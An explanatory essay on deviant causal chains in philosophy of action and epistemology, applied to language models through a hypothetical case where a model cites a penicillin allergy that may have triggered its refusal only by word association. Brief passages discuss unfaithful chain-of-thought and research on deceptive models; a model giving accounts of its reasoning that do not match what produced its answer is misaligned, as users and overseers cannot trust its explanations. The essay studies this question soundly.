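# Deviant causal chains in language models: when a cited consideration changes an answer without being its reason

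## What is a deviant causal chain, and why is dependence not enough?

In a deviant causal chain, a reason causes the result it favours, but in a way that keeps it from being the reason for that result. For example, a person can have a good reason to do something, and having that reason can cause them to do it, even though they don't do it for that reason. Philosophers of action have debated such cases since the 1960s, largely because they undermine an otherwise attractive definition of acting on purpose. The same structure may occur in large language models. A model can cite a fact in defence of its answer, and that fact can have changed the answer, but not through anything that makes the fact a good reason for it.

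The problem developed across two papers by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, both collected in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he argued that reasons must be causes. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he conceded that causing an action is not enough to make something the reason for it.

A causal chain is deviant only in relation to what it would take for somebody to have acted, or concluded, for a reason. Nothing in the chain breaks a law of nature. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, compares this to the difference between a medicine's main effect and its side effects. Side effects are the ones nobody wanted, and nothing in the chemistry sets them apart.

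### Normative and motivating reasons

The word "reason" has two senses, and in these cases a consideration can be a reason in one sense but not the other. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or conclusion, whether or not anybody notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce obesity among children is a normative reason for it, and if the minister introduces the tax because of that fact, it is also the minister's motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, but it would not be her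 motivating reason.

Motivating reasons need not be good, or even true. Othello kills Desdemona for her infidelity, although she has been faithful. The entry uses the play to distinguish motivating reasons from explanatory reasons. The supposed infidelity is what moves Othello as he deliberates, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. So a consideration can help to explain an event without being anyone's reason for acting. For example, fear of blushing often explains why people blush, but it is not their reason for blushing.

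Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing a motivating reason is. Davidson took it to be a pair of mental states, a want and a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers now reject that view and take the reason to be what the person believes, a fact or supposed fact about the world. The choice matters little for deviant cases, because one can describe the same deviant chain as starting from a belief or from what is believed.

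### The 1963 argument that reasons are causes

When "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" appeared, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that giving someone's reason for an action is different from citing its cause. They thought a reason explains an action by redescribing it so that we see how it fits its context. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises an arm, and learning that a turn is coming up explains the movement by letting us see it as a signal.

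Davidson accepted the redescription but denied that it was sufficient. Suppose the driver is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it, and raises his arm. He has a reason to raise his arm, but these facts don't establish that he raised it for that reason, since he may have been waving to a friend.

With any action, a person can have a reason to do it, and do it, but not for that reason. The sentence "he exercised, and he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it" leaves open whether he exercised for that reason. Davidson proposed that causation turns the first "and" into "because". His term "primary reason" means a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. To act for a reason, the agent must have such an attitude and belief, and together they must cause the action.

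The argument is strongest when a person has two good reasons and acts on only one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut, and he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. If the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not, a causal theory can easily explain why the first was his reason and the second was only a reason he had. People don't always know which reason they acted on. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting to save him pain and also wanting him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the kinder motive and be mistaken.

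Opponents of the causal view have since found ways to pick out the operative reason without appealing to causes. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, grants that some of them succeed: Carl Ginet appeals to the intention that accompanies the action, and George Wilson and Scott Sehon to the purpose at which the agent aims. Capraru still defends the causal view, because people quite often do what they have reason to do, and this would look like a staggering coincidence if reasons had no causal power over actions. This seems a fair reply, and it supports the claim that reasons are ordinarily among the causes of what we do. But it doesn't help us decide whether a favourable consideration that causes an action is thereby the reason for it.

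Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that Davidson's 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally, and that Davidson expressly disclaims, in a footnote to the reprinted version, any suggestion that the two conditions are sufficient. In 1963 Davidson hoped that someone could complete the list of conditions, but by 1973 he had given up that hope.

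### The climber

"Freedom to Act" tries to explain what a person is free to do in terms of what they would do, given suitable beliefs and desires. This explanation needs conditions that guarantee an intentional action, but Davidson describes a case that meets the obvious conditions without any intentional action.

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. Together, this want and this belief would make sense of letting go, however wicked that would be. But they unnerve him, perhaps because he is appalled to find himself thinking such a thing. His hands shake, his grip slackens, and the rope slips. He neither chose to loosen his hold nor did so intentionally.

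The climber meets all the 1963 conditions. He has a favourable attitude towards getting free of the weight, he believes that loosening his grip would do it, and together the attitude and belief caused his grip to loosen. But he did not drop his companion on purpose, for his own safety or for any other reason, so the conditions are not sufficient.

Adding a middle step to the story doesn't solve the problem, as Davidson saw. Suppose the climber's belief and want must first produce a further want, to loosen his hold here and now, and that this want must cause the movement. There are then two links to explain instead of one, and nervousness could produce the effect at either one. The attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", but Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. Later philosophers have proposed many repairs, from closer causes to continuous guidance of the movement,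 but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution.

### Counterfactual dependence

A tempting test for whether a consideration was someone's reason is to take it away and see what changes. The test relies on a relation that philosophers call counterfactual dependence. In David Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives it, a single condition applies to a pair of distinct events *c* and *e* that both occurred:

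*e* depends on *c* if and only if, had *c* not occurred, *e* would not have occurred.

To evaluate the conditional, we imagine the smallest change to what actually happened that removes *c*. We hold the past fixed until about the time of *c* and let events unfold from there. The two events must also be distinct. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing part of a word does not cause you to write the whole word.

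If the climber had lacked the wish to be rid of the other man and the belief about how to do it, but the mountain, the rope, the other man's weight and the climber's tired arms had been the same, nothing would have unnerved him. He would have kept his grip and his companion would have lived. The loosening of his grip therefore depends on the wish and the belief, and so does each step leading to it. Without the wish he would not have panicked, and without the panic his hand would not have slackened. Lewis defined a cause as anything linked to its effect by a chain of such dependences, so the climber's wish is also a cause of the fall under his definition.

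Brewer (1995) argues in *Mental causation* that the climber's letting go causally depends on her belief and desire, which give her a reason to let go, but that she does not let go for that reason. The fact that they give her a reason plays no causal role. If the same thought had been just as upsetting but had given her no reason to do anything, her hand would still have slackened.

A second climber weighs the danger, decides that his own life comes first, and lets go. In both cases, the companion would not have fallen if the climber had not wanted to be rid of the weight. Yet the second climber has committed murder, while the first has had an accident. Dependence therefore shows that a consideration affected the outcome, but not how it did so or whether it was the agent's reason. More detailed counterfactuals may well distinguish the two cases. If the companion had been on a safety latch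 that made loosening the grip useless, the second climber would have kept his hold or looked for the latch, while the first, if frightened enough, would have fumbled anyway. Several proposed repairs start with such counterfactuals, but they require much more than checking whether removing the consideration changes the outcome.

The simple test can still help us choose between candidate reasons. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon use counterfactuals this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their example, Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it hadn't been delicious, but not if it hadn't been healthy, then she ate it for her health. This is persuasive partly because we already assume that Mary ate the asparagus for some reason and only want to know which, whereas the climber didn't act for a reason at all.

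An action can also have a reason without depending on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a standard example of what philosophers call pre-emption, in which two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second, seeing this, holds back, but would have fired otherwise. The first assassin's shot caused the death, even though the dictator would have died without it. Davidson noticed that a man may likewise do by choice, from his own wants and beliefs, something that outside forces would have made him do anyway. Removing a consideration that is someone's reason can therefore change nothing, because a second consideration would take its place.

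### How a language model gets from a prompt to an answer

A language model is a mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then combine these lists, so that the result at each token can reflect the tokens before it, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The adjustable numbers are set in training, in which the model first learns to predict existing text and is then rewarded for useful or correct answers. Training and input together thus causally determine the response, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) puts it, while random sampling affects which response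 appears. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because every new token depends on the text so far, the chain of thought can change the answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the answer.

### The penicillin case

Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's note into a model and asks whether amoxicillin, a penicillin antibiotic, would suit the patient's chest infection. The note includes the line "allergic to penicillin". The model advises against amoxicillin and gives the allergy as its reason. When the doctor deletes the line and asks again, the model approves the drug.

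The allergy is a strong normative reason to withhold amoxicillin. It is also the cited consideration, the one given as the reason in the model's answer, and the advice depends on it. Because outputs are sampled, the model might occasionally refuse without the allergy line or approve with it. Lewis's version of dependence for chancy processes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, covers such cases: *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, the chance of *e* would have been much lower than it actually was. If the model refuses in, say, 97 of 100 runs with the line and 4 of 100 without it, the refusal depends on the line in this sense.

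The line could have had that effect in at least two ways. One is through its content. The model's computation might combine the facts that this patient has an allergy, that the allergy is to penicillin, and that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and this combination would make refusal likely. We can call it rational uptake when a consideration influences an answer in this way, through what it means and how it bears on the question.

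Or it might have worked through the word "allergic" alone. In medical writing, "allergic" often appears near "avoid", "contraindicated" and "do not give". A model trained on such text could have learned to refuse more often when "allergic" appears near a question about a drug, regardless of who has the allergy or what they are allergic to. Once the model starts to refuse, it still has to produce some justification, and the most likely one is what a doctor would say after reading the same note, that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

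The second route is a deviant causal chain. The allergy supports the advice and causes it, but its support for the advice plays no part in the causing, just as the advantages of dropping the other man played no part in loosening the climber's grip. The two routes look alike to the doctor because both produce the same recommendation and the same explanation, every sentence of which is true and medically sound. Deleting the line about the allergy reverses the advice on either route. The routes would lead to different advice only if the note were changed in some other way, for instance if it listed the allergy as the patient's sister's.

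These are pure types, and an actual model might do something in between. Association is also not a problem in itself. An experienced pharmacist probably goes from "penicillin allergy" to "no amoxicillin" without spelling out the steps, and we would still call the allergy the pharmacist's reason. The problem with the second route is that its association is too broad, because it links talk of allergies to refusals in general, regardless of the patient or drug. It is hard to say how narrow an association must be before a model that relies on it counts as responding to a reason, and the example does not settle this.

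Research on language models has begun to borrow directly from Davidson. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* asks when a deceptive model has an objective of its own, and uses his distinction between a reason that merely rationalizes an action and one that causally explains it. The paper counts an objective as the system's own only if causal evidence shows that it organizes the behaviour. This requirement follows Davidson's 1963 argument and is a sensible minimum. His 1973 argument shows that "organize" has to mean more than "cause", since on the second route the line about the allergy causes the refusal without organizing anything.

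### Where the comparison with the climber strains

The climber's loosening of his grip is not an action but something that happens to him. As Keil points out, it is not intentional under any description. In another example from "Freedom to Act", a gunman misses his victim by a mile but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. That case is different because the gunman pulled the trigger intentionally.

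A model's advice against amoxicillin answers the question, is well formed, and includes a relevant ground. Even if the crude association produced the refusal, it still looks like a considered judgement rather than a slip, and a doctor could act on it. Anyone who insists that the penicillin case is like the climber's will therefore have trouble saying what corresponds to the slack hand.

A closer parallel comes from the theory of knowledge, where philosophers ask what it is for a belief to rest on a reason. They call this link the basing relation. Causal accounts of it run into the same difficulty, because a reason can cause a belief that is not based on it, as Bondy (2017) notes in *Epistemic basing relation*. Suppose a man learns that a colleague has been falsifying expense claims. The news is good evidence that the colleague is untrustworthy, but it affects him by souring him on the whole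 office, and within a week he distrusts everyone there, including the colleague. The evidence supports his belief about the colleague, he would not hold that belief if he had never heard about the expenses, and he would mention them if asked to defend it. But he would distrust this colleague just as much if someone else had made the false claims, so his belief is not based on the evidence.

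## What is causing an action "in the right way"?

Davidson gave up on saying what it is for attitudes to cause an action "in the right way", but other philosophers have tried. Their proposals handle some cases but not others, partly because causal chains can go wrong at different points.

### Before the movement and after it

*Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (Barry 2009) describes two cases in which Robyn wants a cat off the windowsill and intends to wave a hand in its face. In the first, she remembers how viciously the cat lashes out, and the thought unnerves her and makes her hand shake. The cat sees the shaking hand and jumps down. In the second, she waves as intended, but before the cat notices, the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, and the crash frightens the cat off the sill. In both cases, Robyn's desire to get the cat off the sill causes it to leave, but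 she does not move it intentionally.

When Robyn's hand shakes, the causal chain deviates between her state of mind and her bodily movement. The philosopher John Bishop called this basic deviance, and Davidson's climber is the standard example. When the fan falls, Robyn has already acted, and the chain deviates between her action and its result. This is non-basic deviance, and the standard example is Davidson's gunman with the wild pigs.

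The two kinds differ in whether the chain goes wrong before or after the person acts, not in whether it goes wrong inside or outside the body. Keil cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless substance to cure his nausea. He is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and this settles his stomach. The chain goes wrong inside his body, but only after he has acted, so the case is of the same kind as the example with the pigs.

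Replacing Davidson's beliefs and desires with intentions, as most causal theorists now do, doesn't help either. A climber could intend to let go and then be so horrified by his intention that he loses his grip. In *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, Magill retells a similar example from Harry Frankfurt. A man at a party intends to spill his drink to signal the start of a robbery. When the moment comes, his intention makes him so nervous that his hand trembles and he spills the drink by accident.

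### Matching the agent's plan

The gunman meant to kill with a bullet, not with pigs, so a natural requirement is that things happen as the agent planned. Jerome Shaffer suggested something like this in 1968, in reply to Roderick Chisholm's example of a man who wants to kill his uncle, drives recklessly, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Shaffer proposed that if an end requires some means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if they also bring about the means intentionally. The nephew did not run the pedestrian down intentionally, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally either.

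This is difficult to apply because no plan covers everything. In an example of Carl Ginet's, a footballer shoots at goal, and the goalkeeper deflects the ball slightly but doesn't keep it out. The ball did not travel as the player expected, but he still scored intentionally. If every departure from the plan counts as deviance, then he didn't score intentionally. If only serious departures count, we have to say which those are. Keil compares plans to novels. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about it. Similarly, the gunman's plan includes nothing about pigs, so the stampede doesn't contradict it.

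Christoph Lumer proposed identifying the serious departures by asking whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication. The footballer would presumably have taken the same shot, and the gunman would presumably have aimed better or waited. This test sorts the two cases correctly, but it relies on what the agent would have decided rather than on a comparison of events with a plan he already had.

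Another response is to put more detail into the plan. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that there would always be more to add. Suppose the gunman plans to kill the victim by hitting them in the chest. The bullet hits the chest, where a bulletproof vest stops it, but the blow knocks the victim onto a knife, which kills them. We could add to the plan that the bullet itself must do the killing, but someone could then invent another accident, and so on until the plan contained far more detail than people ever have in mind. Di Nucci also doubts that a perfect match would be enough. He imagines that Ian's bullet follows Ian's planned path exactly and kills Jen, but only because an invisible superhero seized it halfway and steered it there. In Di Nucci's view, the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen.

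Appealing to plans helps even less with basic deviance. Most of us have no plan for how to open a hand, so the climber's slip can't have departed from one.

### Leaving it to science

Alvin Goldman wrote in 1970 that wants and beliefs lead to action in a characteristic way, but that a full description of it would take a great deal of neurophysiology and nobody should expect a philosophical analysis to provide one. David Armstrong later made a similar suggestion, using a computer as his example. A disordered machine can produce the right output without following its standard procedures, and something in the climber may have malfunctioned in the same sense.

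Keil objects that the scientists would not know what to look for. There is nothing physiologically odd about a man whose hands shake when he has a dreadful thought. Somebody must first use ordinary psychological concepts to sort the cases into intentional and unintentional. Only then can a physiologist ask whether the unintentional ones have anything physical in common, and they may have very little.

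Alfred Mele has described creatures for which they would. Their motor system shuts down as soon as anything interferes with an intention's normal guidance of a movement, so none of them could drop a companion out of nerves. Mele does not claim that human beings are built like this. Several philosophers have since looked for the relevant physiology in humans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposals that trace deviance to lapses of attention or to failures in the fine control of movement. Such work might well explain the climber case, but Keil points out that it can't explain the case of the pigs, because the gunman's brain and trigger finger worked as they should.

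### No room for nerves

The climber's nervousness comes between his thought and his movement. Myles Brand therefore required that the mental event directly start the bodily process that produces the movement. Dorothy Mitchell likewise required that the intention still be present when the person acts. If an intention takes effect at once, the agent has no time to become nervous about it.

Bishop replied that even an intention that accompanies the movement could unnerve the agent at the last minute. He also doubted whether it makes sense to speak of the next cause in a chain, any more than of the next point on a line. Keil added that people often act intentionally despite a gap between the intention and the movement, so Brand needs to say what must not happen in the gap, and if he could say that, he would no longer need to forbid the gap.

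Magill objects instead that a reason recommends an action to someone who could still decide against it. An intention that starts the movement before the agent can think again comes too late to recommend anything, so it is hard to see how it could be the agent's reason. Magill notes that the climber and the man at the party are both unnerved by noticing what they are about to do. He proposes that actions come from a mechanism that responds to our attitudes but can't frighten us, because we never notice its workings. This handles the cases involving nerves well, but it covers only deviance that runs through the agent's awareness.

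### Sensitivity to content

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop looked instead at how closely the movement follows the intention. If a climber who drops his companion on purpose had intended to let the rope out slowly, or to open only his left hand, he would have done that. When fear loosens a climber's grip, the movement doesn't depend on such details. On this proposal, an intention causes a movement in the right way only if a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. This is a much better test than asking whether the hand would still have opened without the intention, because neither climber's would have.

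Markus Schlosser similarly argued that the intention must cause the movement by virtue of its content, meaning what the intention is about. In his view, nervousness breaks this connection because it has no content to pass on. Torbjörn Tännsjö answered that contentless links are very common in ordinary action. When he kicks a ball, his wish to kick it causes many small leg movements that are not part of the wish's content, yet he still kicks the ball intentionally.

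Di Nucci thinks Schlosser could answer this objection, since a causal theorist can deny that the small movements are themselves intentional. Di Nucci's other objection is that the climber becomes nervous because of what his intention is about. An intention to have a drink after the climb would not have upset him. So the content of the intention helps to explain why the rope slipped, even though he let it slip by accident.

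Di Nucci's point tells against the phrase "by virtue of its content", but I think less so against Peacocke and Bishop's closer test — 

the climber's horror depended on how terrible the thought was, not on when or with which hand he meant to let go. An intention to cut the rope might have horrified him just as much, and his grip would have loosened in the same way.

Peacocke himself found a case in which even close tracking is not enough. A neurophysiologist reads an intention from a patient's brain, decides to bring about the intended movement, and stimulates the right nerves. The movement matches the intention in every detail, but Peacocke denies that the patient has acted, because people must originate their own actions. He therefore required that the causal chain not run through another person's intentions.

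*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* criticises this rule as arbitrary and uses a case of Bishop's as a counterexample. An assistant holds together two wires that connect a patient's nerves, so that signals from the brain reach the muscles. The causal chain includes the assistant's intentional action, but the patient still seems to be the one who moves. Bishop thought feedback distinguished this case from the neurophysiologist's. Normally, the brain receives information about a limb's position and uses it to correct the movement. This still happens when the assistant holds the wires, whereas in the other case the information goes to the neurophysiologist. Bishop therefore required that any feedback return to the agent, and believed that this completed the definition of a basic intentional action.

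The paper replies that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient and still be the one deciding whether the hand moves. Mirrors and fake images raise a further problem, since they could give an agent feedback that matches the movement only by luck. Bishop could require that the feedback come from the movement itself, but he would then have to say what counts as coming from it in the right way.

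Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that whether an intervention helps a person act or takes the action away from them depends on whose aims determine the outcome. A reliable implant that replaces damaged brain tissue helps its owner act, and so would neuroscientists who had pledged to carry out whatever the owner wanted. But if neuroscientists step in to guarantee a result they chose themselves, the action is no longer the owner's, even if the owner wanted the same result. This distinction seems right, but it depends on the idea that one party rather than another is guiding what happens.

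### Guidance

Frankfurt had argued in 1978 that an action differs from a mere movement because the person guides it while it is going on, not because of what happened beforehand. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction and touches nothing, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. The climber and the gunman lack this guidance, since the climber can't stop his hand from opening and the gunman can't stop the pigs.

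Many causal theorists have added guidance to their list of conditions. Kieran Setiya, for example, requires that the agent's desire cause the behaviour and then keep guiding it towards what the agent wants. Bishop recognised a problem with this approach. The causal theory was supposed to explain agency without presupposing it, and "guidance" and "control" sound like things that agents do. Buckareff tries to avoid this problem by describing guidance as the continuing exercise of an agent's causal powers, including a capacity to respond to reasons until the intention has been carried out. But this capacity may be no easier to understand than control.

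Di Nucci would rather give up the causal theory. He argues that we find the climber and the gunman puzzling because neither controls what happens, which suggests that control is necessary for action. If so, the right mental cause can't be sufficient. He accepts that actions have causes and that intentions may be among them, but he denies that a mental cause with the right content is what makes a movement an action.

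Mele has defended the causal theory against Frankfurt's example of the coasting driver. He argues that the driver can be satisfied with the car's motion only if he wants or intends something about it, and that we can treat that desire or intention as a cause of his coasting. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home and leave the car alone because coasting doesn't interfere with that. This shows that the driver doesn't need an intention to coast. But he does seem to need some aim, since otherwise he would have no reason to intervene if the car drifted towards a ditch.

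Barry argues that theories which explain actions by their purposes, without mentioning causes, also face deviant cases. A hopeless basketball player throws the ball, trying to score with that very throw. The ball is going well wide when an onlooker collapses laughing against a switch and starts a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. The player's purpose explains the throw, and the throw leads to the basket, but he did not score intentionally. Di Nucci can say that the player had no control over the ball, but he still needs an account of control that separates this basket from a skilled player's. He says he has not developed guidance into a full theory.

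### Dispositions

Some recent causal theorists hope to use dispositions, such as the fragility of glass or the solubility of salt, to explain how a reason causes an action in the right way. In *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, Blake-Turner borrows an example from Ernest Sosa. A fragile vase falls, and as it hits the floor, a demon who hates it when fragile things collide with hard surfaces shatters it with a ray. The vase broke when it fell, as fragile things do, and its fragility provoked the demon, but the vase did not manifest its fragility in breaking.

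According to the dispositional theory, a person acts for a reason when the reason causes the action in a way that makes the action manifest the right disposition. Blake-Turner takes this to be a disposition to treat the consideration as a normative reason. Someone with that disposition tends to cite the consideration when asked why they acted, and to stop the action if they learn that the consideration is false or doesn't support it.

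Suppose Aidan and Diana have each drafted a furious email, and each thinks how good it would feel to send it. Aidan sends his for that reason. Diana only wanted the relief of writing hers, but the thought makes her finger tremble with excitement on the mouse, and the tremble sends the email. The same thought caused both clicks, but only Aidan's manifests a disposition to treat the satisfaction as a reason for sending.

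John Hyman also uses dispositions to defend the causal theory, in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) and a later book. Schroeder's *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions* (2019) reports an example from the later book. A man takes a sleeping drug before driving, grows drowsy, crashes and knocks himself unconscious. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, but not in the way that sleeping drugs are meant to. Hyman concludes that deviance is a general feature of dispositions and their side effects. He accepts that nobody can rule it out by definition, but still thinks that desires explain actions causally.

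Schroeder replies that this leaves out what we wanted to know. In his example, he tells an acquaintance about a half-hearted plan to go cycling. The acquaintance describes the local bicycle shop's money troubles and persuades him to help by buying a bicycle there. The plan led to the purchase, but his reason for it was pity. So when we give someone's reason, "because" must mean more than "caused by". Schroeder adds that we can rarely trace how each of our wishes contributed to what we did, so if the causal route determined someone's reason, we could hardly ever say what that reason was. This seems too strong, since it still makes sense to ask what the real motive of Davidson's poisoner was, even though he may be wrong about why he killed Charles.

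One of Blake-Turner's two worries about the dispositional theory is that it may be circular. Diana's click accords with a disposition to treat satisfaction as a reason, since someone with that disposition would also have clicked. But we seem unable to know that the click does not manifest the disposition without already knowing that the thought led to the click in the wrong way.

Blake-Turner offers three replies. First, philosophers disagree about whether acting for a reason involves treating it as a normative reason, which suggests that we can understand the two ideas separately. Second, a dispositional theorist could take manifestation as basic and focus on explaining which disposition matters. Third, vases and drugs have dispositions too, so even if manifestation is left unexplained, a special puzzle about action becomes part of a much more general one. The third reply is the most persuasive,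 but it gives limited practical help. We recognise the demon's interference because we know roughly how glass breaks, and we may know far less about the system we are trying to judge.

The other worry is that the theory no longer needs causation. Davidson needed causes to pick out the reason on which a person acted from all the reasons the person had. In Blake-Turner's example, he has several reasons to bring an umbrella: it is raining, the umbrella would serve as a walking stick, and it goes with his outfit. If bringing it manifests a disposition to treat the outfit as a reason, that may be enough to identify his reason, whether or not the outfit caused anything. Blake-Turner leaves open whether dispositions will save the causal theory or strengthen its non-causal rivals. A causal theorist could answer that ordinary dispositions manifest through causes, as when a blow cracks a vase, and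 that a manifestation without a cause is hard to imagine.

### Doing without a definition

Davidson expected all such projects to fail because he held that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. We attribute beliefs and desires to people as parts of a whole pattern that has to make sense, and too many things can interfere with what they go on to do. A list of conditions under which attitudes always produce an intentional action would amount to a strict law, with no exceptions. If we had such a law, we would no longer need to mention causation, which in his view we do only when we lack exact laws.

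Keil defends this pessimism but still wants to explain what deviant chains deviate from. He answers that we can tell only afterwards. Before shooting, the gunman can assume only that things will go normally. Afterwards, he can mention the pigs and say that he didn't mean to do it like that. The chain deviates from the course of events that would have fitted his intention as he now spells it out. Keil denies that the gunman is changing his story, because his state of mind at the time already settled what he would have said if asked about pigs. A causal theorist can't use this account, since nothing the gunman says afterwards can be among the causes of what he did.

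Davidson's argument, if it works, rules out a definition without exceptions but leaves room for tests that are right most of the time. One such test could be how closely behaviour follows the content of an intention. Tännsjö goes further and argues that the causal theory needs no general criterion of deviance. This is reasonable for the climber, since once we know that nervousness loosened his grip, we don't need a formula that also covers the pigs. But we know this only because Davidson stipulates it. With a real agent, we may have to work out the causal chain before we can judge whether it is deviant.

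### Systems without a body

We aren't told how the causal chain went in a language model, and several of these proposals are little help in finding out. A model has no body, so bodily movement can't mark the line between basic and non-basic deviance. Requiring an immediate cause wouldn't help, because every answer passes through many layers of arithmetic, whether or not it rests on a good reason. Keil's proposal relies on what a sincere agent says afterwards, but the accuracy of a model's account of its own reasons is already in question.

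Sensitivity to content is more useful because we can test for it by changing the prompt, without deciding whether the model has intentions. In the penicillin case, we can change the allergy to latex, or the drug to one unrelated to penicillin, and see whether the advice changes accordingly. Di Nucci's objection to Schlosser applies here too. A model that refuses whenever a note mentions an allergy is responding to something about the note, much as the climber responded to something about his intention. We need to check whether the model responds to the details that bear on this patient and this drug.

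Guidance also has a counterpart in language models. Because a model writes each token based on the text so far, later tokens can correct earlier ones. Suppose a model has begun to advise against amoxicillin when a new line in the text shows that the patient's sister has the allergy, not the patient. If the model would then change its advice, the facts about the allergy are still guiding the answer. As with the coasting driver, we can't tell from an answer that never needed correcting whether the model would have corrected it if necessary.

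A disposition shows itself over many cases, so one piece of good advice can't establish that a model treats allergies as reasons in the way a careful doctor does. We would also need to know how it responds when the allergy is to something else, or when the doctor adds that the allergy was recorded by mistake. Even then, Blake-Turner's worry about circularity still applies in practice, because a model might get every one of these notes right through a separate association for each, without combining the facts about the patient and the drug.

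## What makes a premise the reason for a conclusion?

The theory of knowledge has its own standard example of a deviant causal chain, from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. In it, he suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. He would not believe this if he had not believed that he saw Sylvia, but his belief about his leg is based on the pain, not on having seen her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, deviant chains are the most common objection to causal theories of what a belief is based on.

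We could exclude Plantinga's case by requiring that a reason support the belief, since seeing Sylvia is no evidence that anybody's leg hurts. McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, adds a harder case. Sally has good reasons for a belief, and they make her think about how much she likes butterflies, which causes her to hold the belief. Her reasons both cause and support the belief, as the allergy supports withholding amoxicillin in the penicillin case, but their support for the belief plays no part in producing it.

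### Recognising a reason is not enough

Some philosophers have tried to explain what it is to believe something for a reason without appealing to causes. Keith Lehrer described a superstitious lawyer whose client has probably committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. The lawyer reads in his cards that the client is innocent of the eighth, and he believes it. He then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and he recognizes that it does. But the crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could not overcome his wish to blame one person for all eight, so only the cards keep him convinced. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge, which suggests that a belief can be based on a reason that doesn't cause it.

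Many philosophers, including Alvin Goldman, deny that the lawyer knows. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, describes a case that points the other way. Martin thinks that there is water on Mars and that conditions for life are common in the universe, and judges each to be good evidence of life elsewhere. But months on the academic job market have exhausted him, and his judgement about the water has no effect on him, so he believes in life elsewhere only because of the other evidence. This seems possible, and if it is, recognising that a consideration supports a belief does not make it one's reason for that belief. Likewise, a language model that can explain why a penicillin allergy rules out amoxicillin may still have refused the drug because of something else.

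### McCain: direct causes

McCain's account relies on the idea of an intervention, which comes from James Woodward's theory of causation. An intervention on *X* is an outside change to *X* that can affect *Y* only through *X*, as in an ideal experiment. *X* causes *Y* if, in at least some circumstances, some intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability in a stable way.

On Woodward's definition, *X* is a direct cause of *Y*, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* while every other variable in the set is held fixed. McCain illustrates the difference between direct and actual causes with a saboteur who plants a firebomb in a room full of oxygen. The bomb fails, but a short circuit happens to produce a spark, which starts a fire. The short circuit is an actual cause of the fire but not a direct one, because it makes no difference to the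 fire once we fix whether there is a spark. The bomb is a direct cause because it could have started a fire without a spark, but it is not an actual cause of this fire.

For McCain, a belief rests on a set of reasons, in the sense needed for the belief to be justified, if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each of the reasons is an actual cause of the belief.
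3. The reasons together suffice: if we switched off all the other direct causes and left the reasons in place, the person would still hold the belief.

If we hold the scald fixed and change whether Plantinga believes he sees Sylvia, he will still believe his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia is therefore not a direct cause, and the belief about his leg isn't based on it. The butterfly case fails in the same way. It also fails the third condition, because without the thoughts about butterflies, Sally's reasons would not have produced the belief.

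The account also handles beliefs with more than one sufficient cause. Suppose Sally has good evidence for something that she also badly wants to be true, and either the evidence or the wish alone would have convinced her. She would still hold the belief without the evidence, so a simple test of counterfactual dependence would not count the evidence as a cause. McCain's test for an actual cause allows us to remove the wishful thinking first and then check whether the evidence makes a difference, which it does.

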